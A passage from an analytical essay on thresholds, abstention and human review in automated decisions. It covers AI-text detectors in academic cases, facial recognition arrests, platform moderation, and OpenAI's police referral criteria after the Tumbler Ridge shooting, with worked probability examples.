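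They also took a 100-word passage from each of ten FAccT papers and had GPT-5.5 edit or rewrite it in different ways. Pangram didn't flag permitted edits, such as proofreading, but did flag clearly forbidden uses, such as writing the whole passage from a one-sentence plan. It never flagged passages in which GPT-5.5 completed only the last 20% or less. This evidence is useful because it tests the rule authors had to follow. But with ten passages, zero errors for any one kind of edit is still compatible with an error rate of about 26%.

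One author whose paper the track rejected complained on Reddit. Machine Heart's *When NeurIPS Flags Your Paper as AI‑Generated* describes the debate that followed, including the charge of circular reasoning. Nobody knew independently who had written the submissions, so the high rate of AI writing among them was itself a Pangram result. The FAccT control partly answers this charge, since a detector that flagged academic prose indiscriminately would have flagged those papers too. The control doesn't show where Pangram sets the boundary between heavy copy-editing and AI writing in a real submission.

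Another critic ran Pangram on papers by the track's chairs and got scores between 24% and 69%, according to PulseAugur, a news aggregator. The critic didn't claim the scores proved AI authorship. They would count against Pangram only if the chairs had written those papers without AI. All the scores are below the 80% cut-off, though a paper scoring 69% could have been rejected under the declaration rule.

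Authors also can't inspect the reasons for a score. The Decoder's *AI text detectors struggle when language models mimic an author's style* reports that Pangram's founder has called the system a black box. An author can use drafts to dispute the result, but can't point to a mistake in the reasoning.

### Who had the ideas

Even a perfect detector wouldn't show whether an author had done the thinking. *When is detecting AI-generated text worthwhile?*, a post by Jessica on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, uses a simple model. Suppose 40% of authors write their own papers, 40% let AI do much of the thinking and the writing, and 20% develop their own ideas but have AI write them up. If the detector flags all AI writing and nothing else, two-thirds of the flagged papers come from authors who let AI do much of the thinking, and one-third come from authors who developed their own ideas.

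If rejecting an acceptable paper is twice as bad as accepting a poor one, the threshold for rejection is also two-thirds, so the decision could go either way. If 25% of authors have AI write up their own ideas and only 35% write their own papers, the probability falls to 62%, and the flag alone no longer justifies rejection.

The organisers could reply that their rule covered the writing, so authors who had AI write up their own ideas had broken it too. That is a fair defence of enforcing the rule, but Jessica's model concerns whether the rule is a good one. On that question Jessica is fairly sympathetic to the organisers, seeing the flood of questionable AI-generated papers as the bigger threat for now.

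### The request for an audit trail

The 123 authors could save their papers by sharing an online version history. They had to identify a version from before they used AI, one from just after the heaviest AI editing, and the final paper. They also had to show that the AI had added no new substance and that they had checked its work. The organisers said they would consider other evidence if the authors justified it. This matters for anyone who used no AI and so has no "before" and "after" versions to compare.

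This is deferral, because the score alone didn't decide the outcome. But the organisers put the burden of proof on the authors and would reject any paper whose authors didn't provide adequate evidence by 15 June. They argued that the research community shouldn't be burdened with drawing fine distinctions between responsible and irresponsible AI use. That seems defensible for a conference, where a rejected author can submit the paper elsewhere. It would be much harder to defend in a misconduct case, where a student who happened to write offline could get a permanent record.

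The organisers do not appear to have published how many of the 123 papers avoided rejection. That number would have been the best available evidence of how often Pangram was wrong about real submissions with scores between 80% and 90%. There was no similar check for the 178 papers rejected without an ordinary appeal.

### Newby v. Adelphi University

*Matter of Newby v Adelphi Univ* (Marber, 2026), from a New York State trial court, is one of the few rulings on a detector result. Orion Newby, an autistic first-year student at Adelphi University, submitted a history essay in November 2024. A tutor from the university's support programme had helped him with it. His professor, Micah Oelze, gave it a zero and reported him for using AI, citing a Turnitin score of 100%.

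Newby denied using AI to write the essay but, according to Oelze's report, said he had used Grammarly. Whether that was innocent depends on which features he used. Turnitin says its detector usually ignores Grammarly's grammar corrections but will probably flag text from its generative features. The opinion doesn't mention anyone checking which features Newby had used.

Newby's parents ran the essay through two other detectors, Grammarly's own and ZeroGPT, and he told the university that both had found a 0% chance of AI writing. In December, the academic integrity officer, Michael Lacombe, notified Newby that Oelze had found him responsible. Newby had to attend a plagiarism workshop within 30 days or face a hold on his registration.

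Oelze then emailed Newby to say he had expected Lacombe's office to consider the file and reach its own decision. Instead, he wrote, "it seems like their system defaults you as responsible" unless the student objects again, which he encouraged Newby to do. Newby appealed. Two days later Lacombe rejected the appeal, writing that a group of faculty had found that Oelze's evidence met their standards.

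Nobody seems to have taken responsibility for the verdict. Turnitin leaves the decision to the instructor, Oelze thought he was leaving it to the integrity office, and the office attributed it to Oelze in its notice. Each appeared to be deferring to someone who would weigh the evidence, but the 100% score received almost no scrutiny.

Newby sued, and in January 2026 the court annulled the finding. New York courts give private universities wide discretion over discipline. They ask only whether the university acted arbitrarily, meaning without a sound basis in reason or the facts, and whether it substantially followed its own rules. Justice Randy Sue Marber found against Adelphi on several grounds:

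- **The professor's email:** it "undermines both the strength and substance of the plagiarism claims", which left the finding without a valid basis.
- **No adviser:** the university's code of conduct entitled Newby to an adviser of his choice, and he didn't get the chance to consult one. Adelphi argued that only its separate academic integrity code applied, but the court disagreed.
- **Ignored evidence:** the code required a meaningful opportunity to be heard and a finding based on the preponderance of the relevant information, which is the balance of probabilities. Lacombe hadn't considered the results from the other two detectors.
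- **No real appeal:** Lacombe had issued the original decision and also handled the appeal against it.

The court ordered Adelphi to expunge the violation from Newby's record and cancelled the sanction. It didn't order the tuition refund he had also requested.

The first ground is the most debatable. In the email, Oelze criticised the procedure and offered Newby help, but never said that Newby had written the essay himself. Marber may have read too much into the email, although a professor who still felt sure of the accusation would be unlikely to encourage the student to contest it.

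The court left open whether Newby used AI, whether Turnitin is reliable, and whether a score of 100% could ever be enough. It also didn't say that the two contrary results outweighed Turnitin's. To weigh them, Adelphi would have needed to know how often each detector gives AI-written essays a score of 0%. The Decoder's *Authors Guild test finds some AI detectors perfectly identify human writing* reports that Grammarly's detector was right about all ten human-written articles in one test, while ZeroGPT found some AI writing in every one. If ZeroGPT tends to flag human writing, a 0% result from it is more striking, but a test without AI-written articles can't show how often it gives AI writing that score. Because all three detectors analyzed the same text, they could also make the same errors.

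The ruling protects students most when a university promises fair procedures and then doesn't follow them. If Adelphi had let Newby bring an adviser, considered the other detectors' results and given the appeal to somebody else, and if Oelze had stood by his report, the university might have reached the same finding from the same score. A court with such a limited role could well have let that finding stand.

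## Arrests made on facial recognition matches

Adelphi could expunge Newby's record after a court overturned its finding. Police can also drop the charges against someone they arrested on a false facial recognition match, but by then the person has usually been in jail. ACLU of Florida's *Florida man sues police over wrongful arrest* counts 15 people in the United States known to have been arrested on such matches.

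### How a search produces a suspect

A typical search takes five steps:

1. Software finds the face in an image of the suspect, such as a still from a security camera, and converts it into a long list of numbers.
2. It does the same for every photograph in a database, which may hold booking photos, driving licences or pictures taken from the web.
3. It compares the suspect's list with each stored list and calculates a similarity score.
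4. It ranks the photographs by score and shows the highest ones to an officer or analyst.
5. That person picks a candidate, or decides that none of them fits.

A common measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two lists, $u$ and $v$:

$$s(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

The similarity score equals 1 when the two lists of numbers representing the faces point in the same direction and is close to 0 when they have nothing in common. Vendors may rescale it to look like a percentage.

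A similarity score of 93% means that the software rates two photographs as very similar, not that there is a 93% probability that they show the same person. The formula uses only the two photographs, so the score would be the same whether the database held a thousand faces or ten million, and even if the candidate had been in another country on the day of the crime. The size of the database and the candidate's whereabouts both affect the probability that police have found the right person.

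### When the culprit isn't in the database

A ranked list has a top candidate even when the database has no photograph of the culprit. That candidate is then the innocent person who looks most like him, and a bigger database is likely to contain a closer lookalike. In the earlier example, a false match rate of one in 100,000 produced about 100 innocent matches among 10 million photographs. Keeping the chance of any innocent match to 1% would require a rate of about one in a billion.

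A threshold allows the software to return nobody. Suppose that a search with no threshold puts the culprit first 90% of the time when he is in the database. With a threshold, it returns him 80% of the time when he is there, and returns an innocent person 5% of the time when he isn't. (For simplicity, the search with a threshold never returns the wrong person when the culprit is in the database.)

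| Chance that the culprit is in the database | Top candidate is right, no threshold | Top candidate is right, with threshold | Searches returning nobody, with threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 45% | 94% | 58% |
| 20% | 18% | 80% | 80% |
| 5% | 4.5% | 46% | 91% |

These numbers are invented, and police rarely know which row applies to their case. A local thief with a record is probably in the local booking photos, but a fraudster passing through with a fake licence could be from anywhere and may not be in them.

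Having a person choose from the list is a limited safeguard. The National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers' *Ohio v. Tolbert brief* cites an experiment, published by White and colleagues in 2015, that showed people lists of candidates from software that screens passport applications. The participants made errors on more than half of the adult faces, and passport officers who used the system every day did no better than students. Specially trained facial examiners did about 20 percentage points better, so training can help, but few detectives have it.

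### Osorio v. Kilmer

On 30 August 2024, a man tried to cash a fake cheque at a bank in Florence, Kentucky, using a Texas driving licence that was probably fake too. The teller refused, and he left. *FEDERAL JUDGE RULES DETECTIVE CAN BE SUED FOR JAILING MAN* (Uniting Now, 2026) reports that Detective Ryan Kilmer ran a still from the bank's security camera through face-recognition software, which matched it to two people. One was Alain Vizcay Osorio, who lived in Nebraska and had an old booking photo. The other was a man with a Facebook profile. Kilmer settled on Osorio, but the lawsuit does not explain why.

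The second match should have made him hesitate. The man at the bank couldn't have been both matches, so without a reason to favor one, neither could be more than 50% likely to be the culprit. Osorio's lawsuit alleges that, apart from both being Black men with facial hair, he and the suspect looked very different.

The department's policy treated a match as a lead that couldn't establish a suspect's identity on its own. Kilmer nevertheless applied for an arrest warrant, and wrote that he had used "investigatory tools" to identify the suspect, without mentioning the software. Police arrested Osorio in Florida on 9 January 2025 and sent him to Kentucky, where he was indicted for forgery. He spent more than two weeks in jail before his release on bond. Prosecutors dropped the charges that May, after he proved that he had been at work in Nebraska. (ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over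 Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) dates the arrest to 2024, which is probably a confusion with the year of the cheque.)

Osorio sued Kilmer for false arrest and malicious prosecution. Kilmer denied wrongdoing and asked the court to dismiss the case on the basis of qualified immunity, which protects US officials from damages unless they violated clearly established law. In November 2026, Judge S. Chad Meredith refused to dismiss it. He wrote that the Constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI" that someone committed a crime. He also found "good reason" to believe that Kilmer wouldn't have got the warrant if he had explained how he identified Osorio.

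This early ruling decided only whether the case could go ahead, so Meredith had to treat the facts Osorio alleged as true. Kilmer may still be able to show that he checked more than Osorio alleges. Other courts don't have to follow the decision.

A face search that picks one person out of ten million and is right 18% of the time provides strong evidence, even though it is usually wrong. According to Uniting Now, Meredith compared relying on an unverified match to shaking a Magic 8 Ball, which is unfair as a description of the evidence. The toy's answers are random, so they are equally likely whether or not the suspect is guilty, which gives them a likelihood ratio of 1.

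Judges surveyed about probable cause, the standard for an arrest, put it at around 50% on average. A probabilist could argue that a good search with a strict threshold might exceed that with no other evidence. But Kilmer had no such figure and, according to the allegations, no way to estimate one. The judge who issued the warrant couldn't ask about it either, since the application didn't mention the search. It's less clear what a court should do if police could show that 94% of comparable matches were right. Meredith's wording would still seem to forbid the arrest, and somebody would have to explain why 94% wasn't enough. One practical answer is that corroboration can take little effort. A call to Osorio's employer might have cleared him before he spent a night in jail.

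### Angela Lipps and Robert Dillon

Angela Lipps, who lives in Tennessee, spent about six months in jail after a face match linked her to bank fraud in Fargo, North Dakota. Her bank records placed her in Tennessee at the time of the fraud. The city now faces a lawsuit over the arrest. Techdirt's *How AI Can Lead To False Arrests & Wrongful Convictions* (2026) uses her case to illustrate the danger of low match thresholds, but a low threshold can't explain why she was in jail for so long, since police and prosecutors had months to find out where she had been.

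Robert Dillon's case shows how corroboration can fail. After a man tried to lure a young child at a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach, Florida, police ran a grainy image of him through a face-recognition program. According to ACLU of Florida's *Dillon v. City of Jacksonville Beach* (2026), the program returned Dillon, who lived more than 300 miles away, as a possible match. Local reporters found that it had rated him a "93% match". Police arrested him in August 2024, and he spent a night in jail. In ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2026), Dillon's lawyers say he had never been to the city and argue that police used the software in place of an investigation. They also accuse the police of hiding evidence that he couldn't have been the culprit. No court has yet ruled on whether that is true.

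Before the arrest, police put Dillon's picture in a photo array, and witnesses picked him out. Their identification was not independent of the software's match, because the software had selected Dillon for his resemblance to the man in the image. If the culprit's picture isn't in the array, witnesses who remember his face are likely to choose the person who looks most like him.

Suppose witnesses pick a guilty suspect 70% of the time. If police had found an innocent suspect through an anonymous tip, witnesses might pick him 10% of the time, which gives a likelihood ratio of 7. A witness's pick would then raise a 45% probability of guilt to 85%. If police had found him through a face search, witnesses might pick him 50% of the time, because he looks like the culprit. The likelihood ratio would then be only 1.4, and a pick would raise the probability to just 53%. An officer who sees that the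 match and the witness agree could easily think the case is far stronger.

Detroit police relied on the same combination in 2023 when they arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for a carjacking. The *Amicus Curiae Brief of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2024) supported her lawsuit against the detective.

### State v. Tolbert

In Ohio, the dispute was over a home search. After the murder of Blake Story on a Cleveland street in February 2024, police monitoring street cameras noticed a man who they thought looked like the shooter. They got video of his face from a convenience store and sent it to a state intelligence group. According to the ACLU of Ohio, the group ran it through Clearview AI, whose database holds billions of pictures from the web. The results led police to Qeyeon Tolbert, and they obtained a warrant for his home, where they found what they say is the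 murder weapon.

The trial judge ruled that prosecutors couldn't use the gun. Techdirt's *Ohio Judge* reports that the judge agreed with the defence that the warrant application was misleading and relied on inadmissible evidence. The judge cited Clearview's terms, under which police should treat results as leads and verify identifications independently. Two police employees involved in the search testified that they had never received training in face recognition.

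Clearview may well have correctly identified the customer in the store. The weaker step was a detective's inference that the customer was the shooter, based on his "build, hair style, clothing and walking characteristics". If the face match was 95% likely to be right and the customer was 40% likely to be the shooter, the probability that Tolbert was the shooter was 38%. Even a perfect face match would raise it only to 40%. If police write in a warrant application only that they have "identified" the suspect, readers can't distinguish these two steps.

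The prosecution appealed to Ohio's Eighth District Court of Appeals. NACDL's *State v. Tolbert brief* asks that court to uphold the ruling, arguing that a face match can't positively identify a suspect and that the detective deliberately or recklessly made false statements in the warrant application. When a US court finds such statements, it considers whether the rest of the application would still show probable cause, so prosecutors can save a warrant if the application contains enough evidence apart from the match.

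If Tolbert is guilty, police put the case against a murderer at risk by not looking for that evidence. So police have their own reasons to corroborate a match before acting on it.

### Why "lead only" rules fail

Kilmer's department and Clearview both had rules that treated a match as only a lead. In effect, these rules make the software abstain and leave the judgment to an investigator, but they have several weaknesses.

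Police department policies on facial recognition are hard for an arrested person to enforce. The Kentucky League of Cities (2025) offers departments a model policy under which a violation can lead only to internal discipline or criminal charges. Someone in Osorio's position would have to show that the police broke the law, not just the department's policy.

The rules are also vague about what an officer has to do with a lead. A detective who looks at the two photographs and agrees with the software might think he has verified the match, but he has only repeated the comparison. Evidence that doesn't depend on the suspect's appearance, such as phone location, work records or the stolen money in his account, is more useful. It can take longer to get, and some of it requires a separate warrant.

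Secrecy makes both problems worse. A judge who reads only "investigatory tools" in a warrant application can't ask how good the image was, how many people were in the database or who else the search returned. Requiring police to include these facts would give the judge a chance to catch a weak match before the arrest. ID Tech reports that a New Jersey committee has gone further and advanced a bill to limit the use of face matches in arrest warrants.

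### The British dispute over thresholds

Police can reasonably reply that a lead may be worth following even if it isn't very likely to be right. *AI facial recognition technology under scrutiny in Florida lawsuit* gives the main argument for the technology, that it can help investigators get through huge amounts of material in a fraction of the usual time. If a search is right 18% of the time and a phone call can rule a candidate out, it makes sense to call, but 18% is far too low to justify an arrest. Techdirt makes a similar comparison with tests for infectious disease, where doctors accept more false positives because a professional then investigates each case.

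In December 2025, the Guardian and Liberty Investigates reported on a dispute in Britain over the threshold for facial recognition matches. British police can use facial recognition software to search for a suspect among the custody photographs in the Police National Database. In September 2024, forces learned that the software was more likely to suggest wrong matches for women, Black people and people aged 40 and under. The National Police Chiefs' Council raised the threshold to reduce the bias, then reversed the decision a month later after forces complained that they were getting fewer leads. With the higher threshold, the share of searches that returned a possible match had fallen from 56% to 14%.

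The National Physical Laboratory tested the software and measured how often it returned somebody when the person in the image wasn't in the database. At one setting, these were the rates:

| Person in the image | Searches that wrongly returned somebody |
|---|---|
| White | 0.04% |
| Asian | 4.0% |
| Black | 5.5% |
| Black men | 0.4% |
| Black women | 9.9% |

The forces had a point about the lost leads. If real searches at the lower threshold had error rates like these, at most about 100 in every 1,000 would return somebody when the culprit wasn't in the database, even if every suspect were a Black woman. In fact, 560 in 1,000 searches returned somebody, so at those error rates most of the lists that disappeared at the higher threshold would have been for culprits who were in the database. However, real images are often worse than test images, and a list that includes the culprit can also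 include innocent people.

Although the average error rate was small, the rate for Black women in the test was about 250 times that for white people. Setting a separate threshold for each group would even out the error rates, but police would have to treat suspects differently by race and sex, and guess both from a blurry image. A better algorithm avoids that problem, and the Home Office said it had bought one that showed no statistically significant bias in testing.

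The right threshold also depends on what officers do with the results. If they check every lead against independent evidence, a low threshold mostly adds to their work, although an innocent person may still have to answer questions from the police. If they arrest whoever ranks first, as Osorio alleges Kilmer did, they will jail more innocent people at the same threshold.

### What the known cases can't show

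The number of wrongful arrests isn't enough to work out how often face matches are right. Fifteen wrongful arrests would be 1% of 1,500 arrests made after face matches, but only 0.01% of 150,000, and nobody has a reliable national count of how many such arrests US police have made. Arrest counts also leave out searches that officers abandoned because the candidate was obviously wrong or had an alibi.

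The figure of 15 is almost certainly too low. People who don't know that police used face recognition can't blame it for their arrest, and the *Ohio v. Tolbert* brief cites a 2024 Washington Post investigation that found police seldom disclose its use. Osorio and Lipps could prove where they had been, but someone who had been home alone might have pleaded guilty to get a shorter sentence, and the police would have counted the match as a success.

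Correct matches are just as hard to count, since a guilty person has little reason to publicise one. Police forces could partly fix this by recording every search and later noting whether evidence unrelated to the suspect's appearance confirmed the match, ruled it out or left the question open. Arrests and guilty pleas alone wouldn't reliably show that a match was correct, because a false match can lead to both.

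## Platform moderation and reports to the police

Staff at a large social media platform can look at only a small share of the millions of posts it has to decide about each day, whereas a detective with a face match can spend an afternoon checking one suspect.

### Three bands

A platform can divide posts into three bands by score. Software removes posts above an upper threshold, human reviewers judge those in the middle, and posts below a lower threshold stay up. This is Chow's rule with human review as the form of abstention.

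Suppose a platform receives a million posts a day, of which 10,000 break its rules. It automatically removes the 4,000 posts that score above 0.95, and 100 of those are harmless. The platform then has to choose the lowest score that gets a human review:

| Lowest score reviewed | Posts reviewed per day | Violations among them | Violations left up without review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 5,000 | 3,600 | 2,500 |
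| 0.20 | 10,000 | 5,100 | 1,000 |
| 0.05 | 20,000 | 5,900 | 200 |

Going from 0.50 to 0.20 takes about three extra reviews for each extra violation. Going from 0.20 to 0.05 takes more than twelve.

If the platform has 25 reviewers who each judge 400 posts a day, the posts in the middle row take up all their time. The widest band leaves 10,000 posts unread each day. After a week, a newly flagged post has to wait seven days for review, and by then most of the people who would ever see it probably have.

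The reviewers could check twice as many posts by spending 36 seconds on each instead of 72. Suppose that at the normal pace they wrongly remove 5% of harmless posts and miss 10% of violations, and that hurrying raises these rates to 15% and 20%. At the normal pace, with the lower threshold at 0.20, they would remove 4,590 violations and 245 harmless posts a day. At the faster pace, with the wider band, they would remove 4,720 violations and 2,115 harmless posts. Doubling the number of reviews would therefore remove 130 more violations and 1,870 more harmless posts a day.

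These numbers are invented, but real review teams do fall behind. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that couldn't keep up with the disturbing ChatGPT messages it had to read.

A platform can also demote a post in the middle band, showing it to fewer people. Platformer's *Meta just flipped the switch that prevents misinformation from spreading* quotes Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, as admitting in January 2025 that it demoted too many posts that its systems predicted might break the rules. Demotion needs no reviewer and does less harm than removal, but an author who never learns of it can't object.

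### Choosing which errors to make

Douek (2021), in *Governing Online Speech*, argues that platforms have moved away from the approach of US free-speech law, which judges an individual post by its category, and now give more weight to proportionality and probability. Proportionality means weighing the author's interest in speaking against other people's interests. Probability means accepting that enforcement at a platform's scale always includes mistakes, so the platform has to decide which error rates are reasonable and which kind of error it prefers.

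In the example, human review would change the errors without removing them. The platform could send all 4,000 high-scoring posts to reviewers to protect the people who wrote the 100 harmless ones. At the reviewers' normal error rates, this would save 95 of the harmless posts but leave up 390 violations, and it would use 40% of the day's reviews. Reviewers would probably do better than usual on such obvious cases.

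A user who has lost an account may object that good average accuracy does not address her case. *Of Systems Thinking and Straw Men* is a critical reply to a later article in which Douek calls the usual picture of moderation outdated and too focused on high-profile individual decisions. Concern for overall accuracy is compatible with concern for individual cases. Error rates help a platform set its thresholds, and a wrongly banned user still needs a way to get her own case corrected.

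### Meta's higher threshold

In January 2025, Meta's chief executive announced in *More Speech, Fewer Mistakes* that the company's filters would concentrate on illegal content and severe violations (Zuckerberg, 2025). Meta would act on lesser violations only after somebody reported them. It would also require much higher confidence before its filters removed anything. Zuckerberg accepted that "we're going to catch less bad stuff" in return for fewer wrongful removals.

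Techdirt's *The Good, The Bad, And The Stupid* describes this as a tacit admission that Meta's AI can't handle nuanced moderation at scale. That may be right, but even a much better filter would need a threshold that someone has to choose.

Meta estimated that one or two of every ten removals it made in December 2024 may have been mistakes, according to MRC Free Speech America (2025), a conservative advocacy group. Meta was removing millions of items a day. At three million a day, that error rate would mean 300,000 to 600,000 mistakes daily. The company later said it had halved its mistakes in the United States by the end of March 2025.

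The number of removals fell too, by as much as 50% according to EMARKETER's *Meta’s content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals*. If removals and mistakes both halved, each remaining removal was just as likely to be wrong as before. The share of removals that were wrong may still have fallen, since the two figures don't cover exactly the same content, but we can't tell from the number of mistakes alone.

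Meta also reported that the amount of rule-breaking content was largely unchanged in most areas, with exceptions such as violent and graphic content, which rose from 0.06–0.07% of views on Facebook to about 0.09% in the first quarter of 2025. Meta had also relaxed its rules on subjects such as immigration and gender identity, so some posts that counted as violations in 2024 no longer did. The figures therefore don't isolate the effect of the higher threshold.

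The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *More Transparency and Less Spin* (2025) warned that Meta's enforcement could stop in 97% of key areas. Removals fell sharply but didn't stop, which counts against the most alarming reading of that forecast. EFF, a digital rights group, welcomed Meta's admission that automated flagging causes mistakes, and hoped the lighter approach would apply to everyone and not just to contested US political topics. It mentioned reports of wrongly restricted LGBTQ+ content, but an overall error rate can't show whether the users who post that content are now better off.

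Meta said it wrongly removed less than 0.1% of all content in the third quarter of 2025, according to The Post Millennial. For scale, 0.1% of 100 billion posts would be 100 million. The same announcement said that more than 90% of removals on Facebook were correct, so almost one in ten could have been a mistake. The first figure is low mainly because most posts are harmless, so the second is much more informative for someone whose post was removed.

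### Wrongful bans for child exploitation

In 2025, the BBC reported that Meta had banned Instagram users after wrongly accusing them of breaking its rules on child sexual exploitation. Some lost years of photographs or access to business accounts, and described the distress of being linked to such a crime. Meta restored several accounts after the BBC raised them with its press office. It declined to discuss individual cases, but said it acts on accounts that violate its policies and that people can appeal. It had acknowledged a technical error affecting Facebook Groups but denied a wider problem.

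On a platform with two billion accounts, even a false positive rate of one in 100,000 would mean about 20,000 wrongly accused users. Meta hasn't published the rate for this category, so outsiders can't tell whether the bans came from a small unavoidable error rate or from a faulty system.

A platform has good reason to act quickly on possible child exploitation, because delay could leave a child in danger. That can justify suspending an account on weaker evidence than a permanent ban would need, but not telling the user that she has exploited a child. The platform could say that it has suspended the account while a person checks a particular image. This protects children just as well during the check, without accusing the user before anyone has looked at the image.

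### Reasons and appeals in the European Union

Under the Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms, a platform that removes or demotes a post or suspends an account must normally give the user specific reasons. It must state the rule it applied, the facts it relied on, whether software detected the content or made the decision, and how to challenge the decision. Users have at least six months to complain free of charge, and qualified staff must supervise the outcome, so the platform can't decide complaints by automated means alone. Very small platforms are mostly exempt from the rules on complaints.

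The first decision can still be fully automatic. In the example, if one in 20 of the 4,000 authors complained about an automatic removal, reviewers would have 200 extra posts a day to check, which is manageable. They could then focus on disputed decisions. But innocent people who don't know how to complain, or have given up, would never reach a reviewer.

Users who lose an appeal can go to an independent dispute body. The European Commission says these bodies reviewed more than 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok in the first half of 2025 and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed. This suggests that platforms' internal appeals leave many errors uncorrected. The share of all moderation decisions that are wrong may be very different, because people with strong cases are more likely to persist, and a body may rule for the user by default if the platform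 doesn't supply the disputed post.

### The Tumbler Ridge account

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people and then herself in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account eight months earlier.

In a letter to Canada's AI minister, O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote that automated software flagged the account in June 2025 and that human reviewers then considered whether the user had broken OpenAI's rules and whether to tell the police. They banned the account but found no "credible and imminent planning". ARY News' *OpenAI banned Canada shooting suspect months before attack* (2026), citing The Wall Street Journal, reports that the conversations described violent scenarios and that employees discussed alerting the authorities. OpenAI told 1130 NewsRadio that a referral required "an imminent and credible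 risk of serious physical harm to others".

The Canadian Press (2026) reports that she got around the ban by opening a second ChatGPT account, which OpenAI discovered only after police had released her name.

O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had since made its criteria more flexible, because someone planning violence may never mention the target, the means or the timing to ChatGPT. Under the new criteria, the company would have referred the account. The letter says the work on the criteria began "several months" earlier, so OpenAI may have changed them before the attack. It doesn't mention anyone rechecking accounts already banned under the stricter rule, which would have been a fairly easy way to find people the old threshold had missed.

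The claim that the new rule would have caught this account is also weaker evidence than it seems, because anyone can write a rule that covers a known attacker. The harder test is how many harmless users the rule would report to the police.

British Columbia, which has sued OpenAI in California, claims that "one telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy" (Owen, 2026, *B.C. sues OpenAI*). The RCMP, Canada's national police, said after the attack that officers had visited the family's home several times over mental health concerns and had once seized firearms there, which were later returned to their owner. OpenAI had the conversations and the police had this history, but neither could combine them without a referral. The province's claim is therefore plausible, though nobody can know what officers would have done with a report eight months before the shooting.

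### Banning an account and reporting a person

The reviewers needed evidence that the user had broken a rule to justify a ban, and the conversation itself can prove that. For a police referral, they had to judge what the user might do next, and even a conversation that plainly breaks the rules may be weak evidence of that. OpenAI could therefore be almost certain about the violation and still think an attack very unlikely.

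Suppose reviewers find 10,000 accounts in a quarter that break the rules on violence, and five of the users are planning an attack. All 10,000 bans may be correct, but the average chance that a banned user is planning an attack is 0.05%. Under a strict rule, the platform refers 200 people to the police, including two of the attackers. Under a looser rule, it refers 2,000, including four of the attackers. The looser rule therefore leads to 899 more referrals of innocent people for each extra attacker found.

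If missing a preventable attack is 1,000 times as bad as sending the police to an innocent person, the looser rule is barely worth adopting, and it stops being worth adopting if police prevent only half of the attacks they hear about. The comparison also depends on what officers do. A conversation with the user and a check for firearms harm an innocent person far less than an armed raid, so weaker evidence justifies a referral when the follow-up is gentler.

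In one case, a referral appears to have worked as OpenAI intended. 박 (2026) reports in *챗GPT에 살해 계획 털어놓은 美 남성 오픈AI 신고로 체포*, for the South Korean outlet iNews24, that a 25-year-old man in Florida told ChatGPT in March 2026 that he would kill his former girlfriend by the end of the month. He described waiting for her in a gym car park and claimed to have bought several guns. OpenAI told the FBI, local police arrested him, and he pleaded guilty and received eight years' probation. His lawyer said he had never owned the guns. Police could investigate whether he had, but OpenAI had only his word for it. He had named a victim, a method and a deadline, so even the old threshold would probably have covered his threats.

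OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes the current process. Software flags a conversation or account, and trained staff read it in context. They can dismiss the case, ban the user or escalate it to a more detailed investigation, where mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. The company still tells the police only when it sees an imminent and credible risk, but it can now do so even if the user hasn't spelled out a plan. Users can appeal bans, but an appeal can't reverse the effects of a report to the police.

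Some measures now stop short of a ban. *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) reports that ChatGPT will be able to end a chat if someone appears fixated on violence, and that OpenAI may pause the account if this happens repeatedly. Parents with linked accounts already get an alert when the company deactivates a teenager's account over violence. Ending one chat by mistake does little harm, so the decision to end it requires much less evidence than a report to the police.

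Child exploitation reports follow a different rule. US companies must report apparent cases they learn about to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, which passes reports to the police. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 126,597 such reports for January to June 2026, while the company made just over 200 violence referrals in the third quarter. Part of the gap makes sense because possessing an abusive image is itself a crime, whereas a violent message could be fiction or anger. But images can also be misinterpreted. The New York Times reported in 2022 that Google had flagged photographs a father took of his young son for a doctor. Police investigated and cleared him, but Google still refused to restore his account.

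The Digital Services Act sets a lower threshold for reporting violence than OpenAI does. A company that hosts users' content must promptly tell the authorities about information that raises suspicion of a crime threatening someone's life or safety, including a crime that is likely but hasn't happened yet. It's less clear whether this duty covers private conversations with a chatbot.

OpenAI can give the police the relevant messages and say what its reviewers couldn't establish, without giving a verdict on whether the user is dangerous. Such a referral is still much more intrusive than showing a student her own detector score, because it exposes the user's private conversation to people who can arrest them. Some users may also stop talking about violent thoughts if they expect a report, which would reduce the chance of steering them towards help or warning others.

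OpenAI has promised its first Community Safety Report in early 2027. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, points out that the company has so far given no baseline for its referral figure. The figure alone can't show whether the new threshold is too low or too high. That would require data on how many of the people reported turned out to be dangerous, and how often people OpenAI chose not to report went on to hurt someone.

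## Auditing a system that can decline

A system that can abstain may harm people without accusing them, so an audit has to follow the cases the system declined as well as the ones it decided.

Suppose a university runs 10,000 essays through a detector that answers "AI", "human" or "undetermined". Students working in a second language wrote 2,000 of the essays, and AI wrote 5% in each group. An auditor who knew the author of every essay might produce this table:

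| | First-language writers | Second-language writers | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Essays scored about 80% that AI wrote | 28 of 30 | 12 of 20 | 40 of 50 |
| Coverage | 95% | 80% | 92% |
| Selective risk | 0.7% | 1.9% | 0.9% |
| Accusations that were false | 15 of 315 (5%) | 20 of 80 (25%) | 35 of 395 (9%) |
| "Undetermined" results | 400 | 400 | 800 |
| Of these, staff penalised the student anyway | 20 | 60 | 80 |

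The last column looks fairly good, but the results differ between the two groups. AI wrote 40 of the 50 essays that scored about 80%, so the scores seem calibrated overall, and fewer than 1% of the verdicts are wrong. Within the groups, the same score is too low for one and too high for the other, and a quarter of the accusations against second-language writers are false. Staff also penalized 3% of essays by second-language writers after an "undetermined" result, compared with 0.25% of other essays.

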